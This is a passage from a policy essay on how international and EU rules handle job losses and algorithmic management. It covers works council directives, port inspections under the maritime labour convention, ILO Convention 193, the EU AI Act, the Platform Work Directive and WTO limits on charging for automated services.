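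The new councils could do little to stop a closure, as Renault soon showed. In February 1997 it announced the closure of its car plant at Vilvoorde in Belgium, which employed about 3,100 people, without first consulting its works council. Eurofound's *Renault case and future social Europe* reports that the Commission considered this a breach of the directives on works councils and collective redundancies. Courts in Belgium and France found that Renault had broken its duty to consult, but the company then went through the procedures it had skipped and stopped production that summer.

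Eurofound's *EU continues to feel impact of Renault crisis* (1997) reports that Padraig Flynn, the EU's employment commissioner, reminded governments that they had rejected tougher rules in 1992. Flynn also doubted that the existing penalties deterred companies. A 1998 Belgian law made it harder for employers to carry out mass dismissals before properly consulting their staff.

EU legislators approved a revision of the works council rules in autumn 2025. Managers will have to give a reasoned reply to the council's opinion before making a decision, and governments will have to consider a company's turnover when setting fines. Companies must follow most of the new rules by the beginning of 2029. The European Parliament asked in 2023 for fines of up to 4% of turnover and a way for courts to suspend decisions made without consultation, but the final law requires neither. It therefore makes ignoring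 the council more expensive but does not let the council veto a closure.

### Whether consultation has saved jobs

Consultation can change how a company cuts jobs. Allianz Partners, for example, negotiated for six months and offered voluntary departures. Cases where consultation alone made a company drop a closure are harder to find.

A 2013 European Parliament report suggests that stronger rights for workers may help. According to Parltrack, a website that follows EU legislation, the report found that the member states with relatively few redundancies since the financial crisis all gave workers strong rights to information, consultation and a say in decisions. But some of these countries, such as Germany, also paid companies to shorten working hours instead of dismissing people, so the comparison cannot show how much consultation helped.

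Workers at AKZO's Breda plant achieved more by occupying it on 18 September 1972. AKZO withdrew its closure plan within a week. Staff at other AKZO plants had threatened to support the occupation, and the company said it feared serious disruption across the group. Demand for fibres was also recovering, which made the closure less urgent. The plant stayed open for ten years.

Knotter counted 177 occupations of factories and offices by workers in the Netherlands between 1972 and 2000, 80% of them over saving jobs. At least 58% of all the occupations were wholly or partly successful in the short term, but most of the businesses they saved closed or shrank considerably within a few years. Workers were more likely to occupy a plant when they thought they could win, so these results do not show what would happen if every threatened workforce occupied its workplace.

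Employers can also benefit from threatening to move, even if they close nothing. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) complains that employers increasingly use such threats to win concessions on pay and working time. Consultation gives workers information to help them judge these threats, but it does not make moving less profitable.

EU law limits stronger measures against relocation. In 2007 the European Court of Justice ruled on industrial action against Viking Line, a Finnish ferry company that wanted to use a cheaper Estonian crew. According to Personnel Today's summary of the ruling, unions may take action that stops a company from moving to another member state only if the action is essential to protect jobs or working conditions.

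*Can governments control mass layoffs by employers* examines a case about a Greek law that let the authorities block mass dismissals. In 2016 the court accepted that a country could have such a power in principle, but it ruled against the Greek law because the criteria were too vague and restricted companies' freedom to do business across the EU.

The directives have therefore mostly delayed closures and improved the terms for workers. A few months' notice can still be valuable because it gives people time to look for work or retrain. But a government that wants to keep a call centre open cannot rely on a duty to consult the centre's staff.

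### Ships that change flag but still need ports

The 1975 directive excluded the crews of seagoing ships, although shipping companies can change which labour law covers their staff more easily than most employers can. A ship is mainly subject to the labour law of its flag state, the country where its owner registers it. The owner can switch to another country's law by registering the ship there, without changing its route.

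The ILO's Maritime Labour Convention of 2006 sets common standards for hours of rest, employment contracts, medical care, accommodation and the regular payment of wages. It could take effect without every competitor joining, and came into force in 2013, a year after at least 30 countries with a third of the world's shipping tonnage had ratified it. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands, which register many foreign-owned ships, were among the early members.

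The convention also lets members inspect any foreign ship in their ports and forbids them to treat ships from non-member countries more favourably than those from members. If inspectors find serious violations, they can stop the ship from leaving. Only ships from member countries carry the certificate that normally shortens an inspection. A flag state therefore cannot attract owners by staying out if their ships need to visit members' ports. In this respect the convention resembles the global minimum tax.

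The Paris MoU's *Port State Control* (2026) gives figures for an inspection network that covers most of coastal Europe and Canada. In 2025 its inspectors made 16,474 inspections and detained ships in 688 of them, or 4.2%. They found 51,797 faults, including about 10,700 violations of the maritime labour rules. They detained ships for every kind of serious fault, including fire hazards, so the 688 detentions do not show how often crews' working conditions were the reason.

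A more direct measure comes from a campaign on wages and employment contracts in autumn 2024, when inspectors checked 3,863 ships and detained 30 (0.8%) for serious violations in these areas. The Paris MoU considers this a good level of compliance, but inspectors may miss underpayment if the ship's records are false or the crew are afraid to complain.

A ship's flag still makes a considerable difference. In 2025, 34% of inspections of ships flagged in Cameroon led to detention, as did 28% for Tanzania, compared with 5% for Panama and 2% for Norway. Inspectors choose ships partly by risk, so these figures do not represent whole fleets, but the differences are large enough to suggest that the common standard has not made all flags alike.

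Inspections are also common in Asia and the Pacific. The regional network there inspected 19,980 ships in 2025, about two-thirds of those operating in the area, according to IIMS's *Record number of inspections carried out by Tokyo MOU in 2025*.

Ships that avoid members' ports escape this system. The Paris MoU warns about substandard ships that pass through its members' coastal waters without stopping, and about the growing use of false flags and fraudulent certificates. The convention recommends a minimum wage but does not require one, so an owner can still legally save money by registering a ship in another country to hire a cheaper crew.

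The 2006 convention is only partly responsible for the inspections. An ILO convention of 1976 already let members inspect ships from countries that had not ratified it, and European authorities were cooperating on inspections by 1982. The 2006 convention extended this system and replaced dozens of older standards.

Ships are also unusually easy to inspect because they bring the workplace, the staff and their records into the inspecting country. If an insurer moves its claims handlers abroad, only their decisions reach the home country, and its inspectors would need the other country's help to check the insurer's records against what the staff say.

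### What the successful treaties had in common

The table compares the four cases.

| Rule | What firms could move | Who had to join | Treatment of outsiders | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match convention, 1906 | Production and export orders | Seven countries at first, then more exporters | Import ban | Manufacturers switched to a substitute |
| Hours convention, 1919 | Orders and investment | The main industrial competitors | None | National laws, but few ratifications by large competitors |
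| EU rules on dismissals and works councils, from 1975 | Jobs and production | All EU members, apart from British opt-outs | None | Delays and better terms, but closures continued |
| Maritime convention, 2006 | A ship's registration | 30 countries with a third of world tonnage | Port inspections | Wide ratification and regular inspections |

Under both the match and maritime conventions, employers needed access to members' markets or ports, where inspectors could check whether they had complied. Complying cost less than losing that access, and the first members went ahead without waiting for every competitor.

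Another treaty from the 1906 Berne conference does not fit this pattern. It banned night work for women in industry but did not restrict imports, and nobody could tell from a piece of cloth whether a woman had made it at night. Even so, 14 countries signed it, including Britain, which had refused to sign the match convention. The ILO adopted its own version in 1919. By 1948 that version had 32 ratifications, compared with 25 for the eight-hour day convention, according to the National Library of New Zealand's *List of Conventions Giving Number of Ratifications of Each Convention*.

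Governments most likely joined the 1906 treaty banning night work for women because it changed little for their employers. Britain had banned such work in textile factories since 1844, and several other countries had similar laws. Employers who needed night shifts could often use men. Governments may therefore join a treaty that puts no pressure on outsiders if it requires little change from their own employers.

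The night-work treaty also shows why the number of ratifications is a poor measure of success. The ban kept women out of some better-paid jobs. In 1991 the European Court of Justice found that France's ban violated equal treatment, and several governments then withdrew from a later ILO convention on the subject. They had to undo a commitment that earlier generations had regarded as progress. Any treaty on a technology that changes as quickly as AI carries the same risk.

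Rules on AI at work vary just as widely in cost. Requiring a manager to check each dismissal that software proposes would cost the insurer in the earlier example €20,000 a year. Governments might agree to such a rule without import bans or inspections of foreign firms, but would find it hard to check whether managers really reviewed the decisions. Convention 193 on platform work, like the hours convention, binds only the countries that ratify it.

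A ban on replacing the claims handlers would be far more expensive than the hours convention. The insurer would lose savings worth four-fifths of what it spends on the handlers, while the convention raised labour costs by about an eighth in the example above. Match makers could protect their workers by switching to another chemical at little extra cost, but the insurer has no comparable substitute. Competitors outside the coalition would therefore have a large advantage unless coalition members restricted those competitors' access to customers.

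## What international rules on AI at work now require, and whom they reach

Convention 193, the ILO's *Convention concerning Decent Work in the Platform Economy* (12 June 2026), has more detailed rules on algorithmic management than any earlier worldwide labour treaty, but it covers only digital platforms. It applies to companies that use automated decisions to organise services for customers, such as ride-hailing firms and websites that hand out data-labelling tasks. It protects both employees and self-employed workers. An insurer that employs its own claims handlers is probably outside it, even if software ranks and dismisses them. EU law also covers ordinary employers, and a treaty of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, deals with AI more generally.

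### What Convention 193 requires of platforms

A country that ratifies the convention has to put its rules into practice through laws, collective agreements, court decisions or a mixture of these. The rules on automated systems are short:

- Article 13: Before people start work, the platform must tell them and their representatives if automated systems monitor, evaluate or make decisions about their work. It must also explain how far this affects their working conditions or their access to tasks.
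- Article 14: Platforms must use these systems responsibly, in line with fundamental rights at work such as freedom from discrimination and collective bargaining.
- Article 15: Workers can ask for a written explanation of significant automated decisions that harm their working arrangements and access to work. If the decision withholds pay, suspends an account or ends the work, they can also ask for a review.
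- Article 17: Governments must forbid platforms to suspend or dismiss workers on discriminatory or otherwise unlawful grounds.

Under Article 15 of the convention, a driver whose account Uber's software had blocked could demand reasons and a review, but only after losing access to work. The convention does not require a person to make the original decision. De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, argues that a person must carry out the review and be able to reverse the decision, because software that checked the same data again would repeat the same mistake. This reading is sensible, but Article 15 requires only "appropriate human involvement" and a review "as appropriate", so a government could require less.

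De Stefano also reads Article 17 broadly, taking "unlawful" grounds to include arbitrary ones that breach legal principles such as good faith, and "suspension" to include quietly sending a worker fewer tasks. This reading would help workers in Germany, where contract law includes a general duty of good faith. English law has no such general duty, so Article 17 might add little to what is already illegal there.

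Governments can also narrow the convention when they ratify it. Article 2 lets them exclude "limited categories" of platforms or workers where substantial special problems arise. They must first consult employers and unions, then report their reasons to the ILO and, where practicable, extend the protection later. A government that hoped to attract data-labelling platforms might try to exclude online workers, whose work is the easiest to move.

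Article 24 requires governments to protect platforms' commercially sensitive information. A platform could use this to resist explaining how its software ranks people. De Stefano notes that negotiators, including Mexico's government, made clear that commercial secrecy must not become a general excuse for withholding information from workers or inspectors.

The right to an explanation in Article 15 also covers only decisions that an automated system generates. Remotasks gave workers in Kenya no clear reason when it shut them out. Even if Kenya had been a member of the convention, the workers might not have received one, because managers had probably made the decision to leave the country.

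### Whether a platform can choose the applicable law

A platform can hire people in dozens of countries under one standard contract that names a single country's law and courts. Uber's contract with drivers in Ontario, for example, applied Dutch law and required arbitration in the Netherlands, with upfront fees of about $14,500. The fees were close to the yearly income of the driver who challenged the arbitration clause. Canada's Supreme Court refused to enforce the clause in *Uber Technologies v. Heller* (2020).

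Article 19 of Convention 193 provides that the law of the country where the work is done should "preferably" govern workers' terms and conditions. This preference does not apply if national law or another international agreement provides otherwise, and "contractual arrangements" are also taken into account. Article 21 requires governments to ensure that workers and platforms have easy access to fair ways of resolving disputes and to effective remedies.

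De Stefano argues that the two articles together limit forum shopping, in which a company chooses whichever country's law or courts suit it best. Enforcing a clause that makes a claim too expensive to pursue would defeat the access that Article 21 guarantees. This matters most for self-employed workers, because rules that protect employees from a foreign choice of law, such as those in Rome I, may not cover them.

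The argument works well against a clause like Uber's, since a $14,500 fee is not easy access. It is weaker if the platform chooses a lenient law but gives workers easy access to a tribunal that will apply it, such as a free online arbitrator, because Article 21 does not specify which law a tribunal must apply and Article 19 states only a preference.

Another part of Article 24 provides a better legal basis. It requires each member to apply the convention to platforms operating in its territory and to people working there, so a government could make the right to an explanation mandatory for everyone who works in the country, whatever their contract says. De Stefano recommends such mandatory rules, along with limits on contract clauses that send disputes to foreign courts. The convention clearly allows these measures, but it is debatable whether it requires them.

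The negotiating record will not settle the matter, because the employers' and workers' spokespersons agreed on Articles 14, 15, 17 and 19 in private. De Stefano, a law professor who describes this process, assisted the workers' side in the negotiations and had drafted a model convention for the international union confederation. Employers' lawyers will probably give more weight to the word "preferably".

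Even the strictest reading of Article 19 would not stop a platform from moving work to another country. If the platform gives labelling tasks to people in a non-member country, that country's law applies as the law of the place of work. The choice-of-law rule prevents a platform from avoiding a country's law through paperwork alone while its workers stay there.

### No duty to cooperate, and no known ratifications

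No article of the convention requires member states to cooperate internationally to ensure compliance, although an entry in Eurofound's database of platform-economy initiatives describes them as having to do so. The preamble only mentions that customers, workers and platforms may be in different countries. The idea seems to come from a resolution that accompanied the convention. The ILO's *How will the new convention n°193 promote decent work* explains that this resolution underlines the relevance of cooperation between governments.

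If Kenya ratified the convention and its labour inspectors needed records from a platform in California, the convention would not oblige American authorities to help, even if the United States had ratified it too. Under the ILO's constitution, ratifying a convention does not itself weaken national laws that give workers better protection, but this does not forbid a parliament to change them. The same database entry misstates this when it describes the convention as prohibiting any reduction of existing national labour rights.

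The convention takes effect 12 months after two countries have registered their ratifications, and at first only for those two. As of early December 2026, no country is known to have ratified it. If the second ratification came at the end of 2026, the convention would take effect at the end of 2027. AlgeriaTech reports that governments have 12 months from the convention's adoption to submit it to their parliaments or other competent authorities. Those bodies do not have to approve it.

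Unions in Mauritius met the labour minister in September to press for ratification, according to *Mauritius*, a report by BWI, an international federation of construction workers' unions. In *ILO adopts convention governing platform workers*, the law firm Littler considers ratification unlikely in the United States, whose government opposed the convention, and more likely in many European countries. The rules would still affect American companies wherever they use platform workers in a country that has ratified and implemented the convention, according to the National Law Review.

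Because the threshold is low, hesitant governments cannot block the convention the way they could have blocked the match ban planned in 1905. But a treaty between two small countries would put little pressure on anyone else. Convention 193 has no equivalent of the maritime convention's port inspections, so a platform from a non-member country can sell services in a member country without showing how it treats its workers elsewhere.

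Once the convention is in force, members cannot leave it for ten years, and after that they can leave only during a one-year window each decade. This gives workers and platforms some certainty, but any rule that turns out badly would be slow to undo. Countries can, however, adopt a revised convention in the meantime.

### The EU AI Act and ordinary employers

The AI Act covers employers in any industry. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI systems for recruiting and selecting staff, for decisions about promotion, dismissal and working conditions, for monitoring and evaluating performance, and for allocating tasks based on a person's behaviour or traits. Software that ranks an insurer's claims handlers by performance would be on the list.

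The company that develops such a system must manage its risks, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. The employer must follow the developer's instructions, assign trained people with the authority to oversee the system, and inform affected workers and their representatives before using it. Workers can ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision that has legal or similarly serious effects, if they believe the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act does not entitle a dismissed worker to a new decision or to reinstatement.

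Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk uses of this kind to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reported in July (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). A ban on most systems that infer workers' emotions has applied since February 2025, and the GDPR's limits on fully automated decisions still apply.

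The Act applies to companies that put an AI system on the EU market, organisations in the EU that use one, and foreign companies whose systems' output is used in the EU. The rule on output matters if a foreign parent company runs the ranking software and sends the results to its European subsidiary.

The Act can apply to companies outside the EU without their governments' agreement. In this respect, it is more like the match treaty's import ban than Convention 193. But it protects workers outside the EU only incidentally. If the insurer moves its claims handlers abroad, the Act no longer covers a local manager's use of the rankings, even if the handlers settle claims for EU customers. The developer might still follow the Act for its European sales, and the handlers would then benefit from a better-documented product.

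### The Platform Work Directive and a possible wider law

The EU's 2024 Platform Work Directive protects workers earlier than Convention 193 does. A person must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. The platform must give written reasons and, if the worker requests a review, reply within two weeks. The directive also bans platforms from processing data about workers' emotional state or private conversations, and from using data to predict whether they will join a union.

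These rules on automated management protect self-employed platform workers as well as employees. The directive also requires each country to presume that a platform worker is an employee if the facts indicate that the platform directs and controls the work. The platform can try to prove otherwise.

The directive's test for which work it covers is much firmer than Article 19's "preferably". It applies to work performed in the EU, wherever the platform has its headquarters and whichever law would otherwise apply. A food-delivery company can avoid it only by giving up European deliveries, but a labelling website can avoid it by offering the same tasks to people in Kenya or the Philippines instead of Spain.

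EU governments had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Until a country does so, its platform workers may be unable to rely on the new rules against a private company, because a directive normally binds governments and reaches firms only through national law.

An insurer's call centre is outside the directive unless it hires staff through a platform. In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose similar rules for all workplaces. These rules would require employers to inform and consult staff about algorithmic management and to have people make decisions on hiring, dismissal and pay. The same month, the Commission began consulting unions and employers on a planned Quality Jobs Act that could cover algorithmic management. Both the Parliament and national governments would have to approve any such law.

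If it became law, the difference between platforms and other employers would largely disappear in the EU. The insurer could not let software dismiss a handler in any member state. Each check by a manager would cost about €200 in the earlier example, so the rule alone would give the insurer very little reason to move the jobs.

### The Council of Europe's convention on AI

The Council of Europe's 2024 Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is open to countries outside Europe, and the United States, Canada and Japan have signed it. It requires members to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when AI systems are developed or used. It has no chapter on employment, but its principles include equality, transparency and privacy, all of which affect algorithmic management.

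The treaty is more demanding for public bodies than for private employers. Members must apply its rules to government agencies and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each member can either apply the same rules or take "other appropriate measures" that meet the treaty's aims. Two members could therefore treat the same insurer quite differently.

The treaty goes further than Convention 193 in some ways. It requires that people get enough information to contest decisions that an AI system made or substantially influenced, if the system significantly affects their human rights. This would include a dismissal that a manager approved after reading a software ranking. The treaty also explicitly requires its members to cooperate, which Convention 193 does not. But each country decides which employers and workplaces its laws cover, and the treaty binds only countries that ratify it.

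### Complying on paper

A company can also avoid a rule without relocating. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) look for ways a company could follow the letter of the AI Act while defeating its purpose. It might try to place its software outside the Act's scope, use an exemption, or have the software classified in a category with lighter duties.

They had little direct evidence because most of the Act did not yet apply, so they relied on precedents from other fields. For example, Chrysler designed a 2001 car to count as a light truck under American environmental rules. Their examples are therefore warnings about what companies could do, and several are less convincing when applied to employers.

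The most obvious way to try to avoid the Act is to have a manager approve the software's decisions, but this would be a weak defence for the insurer. Yew and colleagues suggest that a company could argue that software is not autonomous enough to count as an AI system if it only gives advice that a manager can ignore. However, the Act's definition explicitly includes systems that produce recommendations, and its high-risk list includes systems that evaluate performance.

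A human signature helps a firm more under laws that cover only automated decisions. Convention 193's right to an explanation applies only if a system generated the decision, so a platform could try to avoid it by claiming that its staff decide. Courts have begun to examine such claims. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court found that human involvement in some of Uber's dismissals was little more than symbolic. The same year, the European Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision under the GDPR if a lender relies on it heavily.

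A company could also have software and a manager outside the EU select the handlers to dismiss, and send only the manager's decision to the European office. Yew and colleagues think the company could then argue that nobody had used the software's output in the EU, though they acknowledge that the Act's drafters foresaw something similar in Recital 22. A court would have good reason to reject the argument if the manager merely passed on the software's list, but rejecting it would be harder if the manager had investigated each case.

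A firm that processes data elsewhere may still have to defend a case under local law. Yew and colleagues describe how Google argued that an Illinois law on biometric data did not apply because it processed the data on remote servers. The court refused to dismiss the case, noting that people in Illinois had taken and uploaded the photographs the data came from.

Firms may avoid the AI Act most effectively by replacing AI with simpler software, because the Act does not cover programs that only carry out rules written by people. If the insurer's program dismisses every claims handler who settles fewer than 20 claims a day, it is probably not an AI system, even though it might treat handlers more crudely than an AI system would. Convention 193 would cover a platform that used the same program, because the convention refers to automated systems based on algorithms "or on similar methods" and never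 mentions AI. The GDPR's restrictions on fully automated decisions would still apply to the insurer.

Other methods mostly shift legal duties to someone else. A developer could sell a general-purpose model instead of a staff-ranking product, much as Yew and colleagues imagine for education software. If the insurer then used the model to rank its handlers, the insurer could take on the developer's legal duties as well as its own. The exemption for free and open-source software doesn't cover high-risk systems. The research exemption covers only systems whose sole purpose is scientific research, which is hard to claim for a trial that ends in real dismissals.

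The costs also make firms more likely to look for loopholes than to leave. Yew and colleagues cite an estimate of up to €400,000 for making an AI system comply with the Act. Moving the insurer's 1,000 jobs would cost €40 million in severance and set-up costs, a hundred times as much. A legal opinion or a simpler program would be cheaper than complying or moving.

The table summarises the four sets of rules and the move that would most clearly avoid each of them.

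| Rule | Decisions covered | Connecting factor | Legal force | Move that would avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convention 193 | Platforms' automated decisions on tasks, pay and accounts | Platform operates, or person works, in a member country | Binding after ratification; not yet in force | Give online tasks to people in non-member countries |
| EU AI Act | Hiring, monitoring, promotion and dismissal with AI | System sold or used in the EU, or its output used there | Binding; most employment duties start in December 2027 | Use a simple rule-based program, or move the jobs |
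| EU Platform Work Directive | Platforms' automated monitoring and decisions | Work performed in the EU | Binding on EU governments, which had to pass laws by December 2026 | Give online tasks to people outside the EU |
| Council of Europe convention | AI uses that affect human rights, mainly by public bodies | Left to each member's law | Binding on countries that ratify, once in force | Operate where the law demands less of private firms |

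### Guidelines that leave out labour standards

Outside platform work, most international statements on AI and employment are voluntary. For example, the ILO has adopted conclusions on AI in manufacturing. According to IndustriALL, a global federation of industrial unions, the conclusions link productivity to wages, working conditions and employment, and call for stronger labour inspection. Such conclusions can guide governments, but a dismissed factory worker cannot enforce them in court.

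Governments, companies and other organisations have also published many ethics guidelines. An ILO working paper from October 2026 cites a review of 245 of them. More than 60% discuss AI in connection with work, but fewer than 20% mention the ILO or the international labour standards it sets, according to Human Resources Director's *AI ethics guidelines overlook labour standards, ILO paper finds* (2026).

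The review, *Governing AI in the World of Work*, used language models to classify the documents, so the exact percentages depend partly on how accurately the models classified them. It also found that slightly more guidelines refer to basic labour rights without naming the ILO. The number of conventions a guideline cites is not a measure of how well it protects workers in practice.

More importantly, Jordi Agustí-Panareda and Daniel Samaan found in their working paper that AI ethics, which concentrates on individuals, has no clear equivalent to the right to collective bargaining. A driver who receives an explanation may learn that a low acceptance rate led to fewer trips, but a union could negotiate over whether the software should use acceptance rates at all. De Stefano argues that Article 14 of Convention 193 supports such bargaining because it ties the use of automated systems to fundamental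 rights at work.

### Decisions to replace workers

None of these rules prevents an employer from replacing workers with AI. People usually make that decision, as they did at Allianz Partners, and a manager could satisfy even the wider law that the European Parliament requested by signing each dismissal. The AI Act classifies software that manages staff as high-risk, but it does not classify software that does their work that way merely because it eliminates jobs.

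Convention 193 comes slightly closer to addressing job losses when a platform replaces workers gradually. Suppose a ride-hailing company adds driverless cars and its software sends them more and more of the trips. A driver who loses much of his or her work could ask for a written explanation under Article 15 and learn that driverless cars got the trips, but would have no right to get them back. Article 7 requires governments to promote decent work and skills on platforms, but it does not require platforms to keep any number of workers.

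An older ILO treaty, the 1982 Termination of Employment Convention (No. 158), addresses the subject more directly. It requires employers to have a valid reason for dismissing a worker and to consult workers' representatives about dismissals for technological reasons. But it accepts the operational needs of the business as a valid reason, so an employer can usually justify replacing staff with software. About 35 countries are party to it, including France and Spain but not China, Germany, the United Kingdom or the United States.

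The binding limits on replacing staff therefore come mainly from general employment law, such as the EU's duty to consult before mass dismissals and the Chinese labour law that courts applied to Zhou's case. The AI Act may give firms a slight incentive to replace staff rather than manage them with AI, because its employment rules would apply if the insurer used software to rank its handlers but not if it used software to do their work. This is unlikely to affect the insurer's choice, because compliance would cost €400,000, or 1% of the €40 million a year it would save by replacing them.

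## Whether trade law allows a coalition to act against firms outside it

Unlike the match and maritime conventions, Convention 193 puts no pressure on outsiders. A coalition could add its own border measure, but most countries belong to the WTO, whose agreements limit how members may treat each other's goods and services.

Suppose each of the insurer's 1,000 claims handlers settles 4,400 claims a year, and the coalition's governments charge €5 for every claim that software settles without a human. The insurer closes its claims department and hires a company in the neighbouring country to settle the same 4.4 million claims with AI. That country has no such charge and no comparable protection for workers. The coalition then extends the charge to imported claims handling, except from countries with equivalent protection. This costs the insurer €22 million a year. The neighbour, a WTO member,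 complains.

### Goods, services and earlier commitments

The WTO has one agreement for goods, the GATT, and another for services, the GATS. A company that decides an insurer's claims and sends back the results supplies a service. If it sells the insurer the software instead, the classification is less clear. Jose (2026), in *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy*, explains that WTO members have never settled whether electronic transmissions are goods or services. India and South Africa count downloaded software, films and video games as digitised goods. But an insurer that ran the software itself would be settling claims at home, where it would owe the ordinary €5 anyway.

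Under the GATS, each country lists the services it opens to foreign suppliers, with separate entries for services supplied across borders. The agreement's annex on financial services includes claim settlement, and many wealthy countries followed an optional text that opens claim settlement to suppliers abroad. Developing countries often promised less on cross-border services, so they would have more freedom to impose the charge.

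A government can't easily avoid its trade commitments by arguing that it made them before modern AI existed. *AI, Job Displacement, and the WTO* (Chen, 2025) discusses a dispute over online gambling in which the United States had opened "other recreational services" to foreign suppliers. The WTO panel decided that this included online betting, because a cross-border commitment covers every means of delivery unless the country's list of commitments limits it. Chen infers that old commitments could also cover services delivered by AI.

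Three obligations then matter. Market access mainly forbids quotas and similar limits. The ban on online betting counted as a quota of zero, but a €5 charge is not a quota. National treatment requires a country to treat foreign suppliers no worse than domestic suppliers of "like" services, in the sectors it has opened. The most-favoured-nation rule forbids a country from treating one WTO member's services worse than like services from any other country, and it generally applies even in sectors the country has not opened.

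### Whether a person and a program supply "like" services

Whether two services are alike depends mainly on whether they compete. Chen sees a strong argument that human and AI services are not alike but regards the outcome as uncertain. However, a chatbot and a call-centre agent can solve the same problem for a customer, and governments want to protect the agent because the two compete. A policyholder who receives €800 for a broken window may not know whether a person or an AI system approved the payment.

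If the services are alike, even a uniform charge on automated claims carries some legal risk. Suppose people still settle 80% of the claims handled inside the coalition but only 10% of those handled abroad. The charge then applies to 20% of domestic claims and 90% of imported ones. The neighbour could argue that this favours domestic suppliers, and the coalition would reply that foreign firms pay more because they automate more.

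The exemption for countries with equivalent protection is harder to defend. Two foreign companies may use identical software, yet only the one from a country without equivalent labour law pays. Their services are alike, so the exemption probably breaches the most-favoured-nation rule. The GATS lets countries with a broad agreement on services favour one another, but they may not use the agreement to raise barriers to outsiders.

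### Public morals and policyholders

The coalition could still try to justify a breach under an exception for measures necessary to protect public morals, meaning a community's standards of right and wrong. Chen argues that WTO members should recognise that this exception covers measures that protect workers from machines. Chen is proposing new law, and accepts that it is unclear whether any existing exception covers job losses caused by AI.

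The public morals defence suits a ban on forced labour better than a charge on automation. The coalition lets its own insurers replace their claims handlers if they pay €5 a claim, so its governments would struggle to argue that the practice is immoral. The coalition would also have to avoid arbitrary discrimination. In the gambling case, the United States convinced the appeal judges that its ban protected public morals, but it lost partly because it could not show that the ban also applied to domestic companies taking remote bets on horse races.

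A flexible test of equivalent protection would have a better chance. In 1998 the appeal judges ruled against an American ban on shrimp from countries that did not protect sea turtles by American methods. In 2001 they accepted a revised ban that allowed other methods of comparable effectiveness. The case concerned conservation, which has its own exception in the rules on goods, but it suggests that a coalition should accept severance pay or retraining as an alternative to its charge.

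The coalition would have firmer legal support for a rule that protects policyholders, because the GATS lets governments regulate financial services for prudential reasons, including this one. It could therefore require a person to review every rejected claim from its residents. Chen considers this exception unsuited to labour shocks, and a panel might reject the coalition's use of it if the real aim was to save jobs.

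The table shows how the legal risk changes with the design, for a country that has opened claims settlement to foreign suppliers.

| Measure | Main legal obstacle | Needs an exception |
|---|---|---|
| €5 on every automated claim, at home or abroad | Foreign suppliers may pay more often | Perhaps not |
| The same, but with exempt countries | Most-favoured-nation rule | Probably |
| €5 on imported claims only | National treatment | Yes |
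| Ban on imported automated claims | Market access | Yes |

The uniform charge is the safest of these, and it still prevents the insurer from avoiding the €5 by moving the work abroad before automating it. But it gives the neighbouring country no incentive to protect its own workers. The coalition could restore part of that incentive by deducting any automation tax the supplier has already paid. The deduction would depend on the supplier's tax bill rather than its nationality.

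### Chen's case for new WTO rules

Chen expects governments to respond to AI-driven job losses with trade measures, whether or not these are legal, and wants the WTO to change its rules to allow them before that happens. The essay finds gaps in three areas.

The GATS divides services into sectors, but a single AI system can work in finance, law and transport at once. The GATS also has no safeguard, which is a temporary restriction on imports that seriously harm a domestic industry. WTO members agreed in the 1990s to negotiate one for services but have never adopted one. Opponents reply that a country can withhold commitments in sensitive sectors or use the existing exceptions. Chen answers that the gambling decision has already extended old commitments to new technology.

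Safeguards exist for goods, but they apply to one product at a time, and exporting countries can seek compensation. Authorities have to weigh sales, output and profits as well as employment. An industry that replaces its workers with imported AI may become more profitable, so job losses alone may not count as serious injury.

WTO subsidy rules likewise cover only goods, so if a government subsidises an AI company whose software replaces call-centre staff abroad, the countries that lose the jobs have no clear remedy. But if WTO members extended these rules unchanged to services, they could block subsidies that help workers. In Chen's example, a government pays call centres to retrain staff and use locally developed AI that assists them. The condition that the AI be local could make the payments illegal.

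Chen proposes several changes:

- WTO members would formally declare that AI that replaces workers and AI that assists them are not "like" products or services.
- A new AI safeguard would cover both goods and services, in several industries at once if necessary. Actual or potential job losses would be enough to trigger it, and developing countries that used it would not owe compensation.
- Tighter rules would limit subsidies for AI that replaces workers. Governments could subsidise retraining and assistive AI more freely, in some cases even with local-content conditions.
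- An adjustment fund would help poorer countries pay for training and social protection.

The safeguard would be much easier to trigger than today's, and Chen would pair such flexibility with time limits and transparency to prevent abuse. But the safeguard applies only to imports. If the insurer buys software from a domestic company, its 1,000 handlers still lose their jobs, and there are no imports to restrict.

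These reforms also have poor prospects for now. On 30 November 2026 the WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, told members that substantive talks had not resumed in any area of negotiation (WTO, *Director-General urges members to turn engagement into results ahead of next Ministerial*, 2026). The next ministerial conference is due in 2028.

### Disguised protectionism

The United States recently turned a labour standard into a general tariff. Its July 2026 tariffs over forced labour apply to 60 economies (USTR, 2026). According to Thompson Hine's *USTR to Implement Tariffs in Section 301 Forced Labor Investigations* (2026), even economies that already ban imports made with forced labour, or have committed to do so in a trade deal with the United States, face a 10% tariff. Brazil faces 12.5%. On $100 million of taxed exports, moving from the higher rate to the lower one would reduce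 the tariff bill from $12.5 million to $10 million.

The timing also raises suspicion. WTOP News' *Trump imposes double-digit tariffs on dozens of countries* (2026) reports that President Trump imposed stopgap levies after losing at the Supreme Court, and that the new tariffs arrived just as those levies were about to expire. Newton (2026), in *From condemnation to consequences on forced labor*, defends the tariffs as a move from condemning forced labour to imposing consequences that could change behaviour. Tariffs can do this, but a difference of 2.5 percentage points gives a government little reason to change its law.

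A coalition could avoid this problem by waiving its charge for suppliers that comply and by charging its own firms the same amount. It would have a harder time answering the objection that foreign AI harms workers no more than domestic AI does.

### AI that assists workers can also replace them

Chen acknowledges that it may sometimes be infeasible to separate AI that replaces workers from AI that assists them. The same program can do both. Suppose the insurer keeps people in charge of every claim but gives them software that drafts the decisions, which lets each handler process 100 claims a day instead of 20. The insurer then needs only 200 handlers instead of 1,000, so 800 people lose their jobs to software that assists those who remain.

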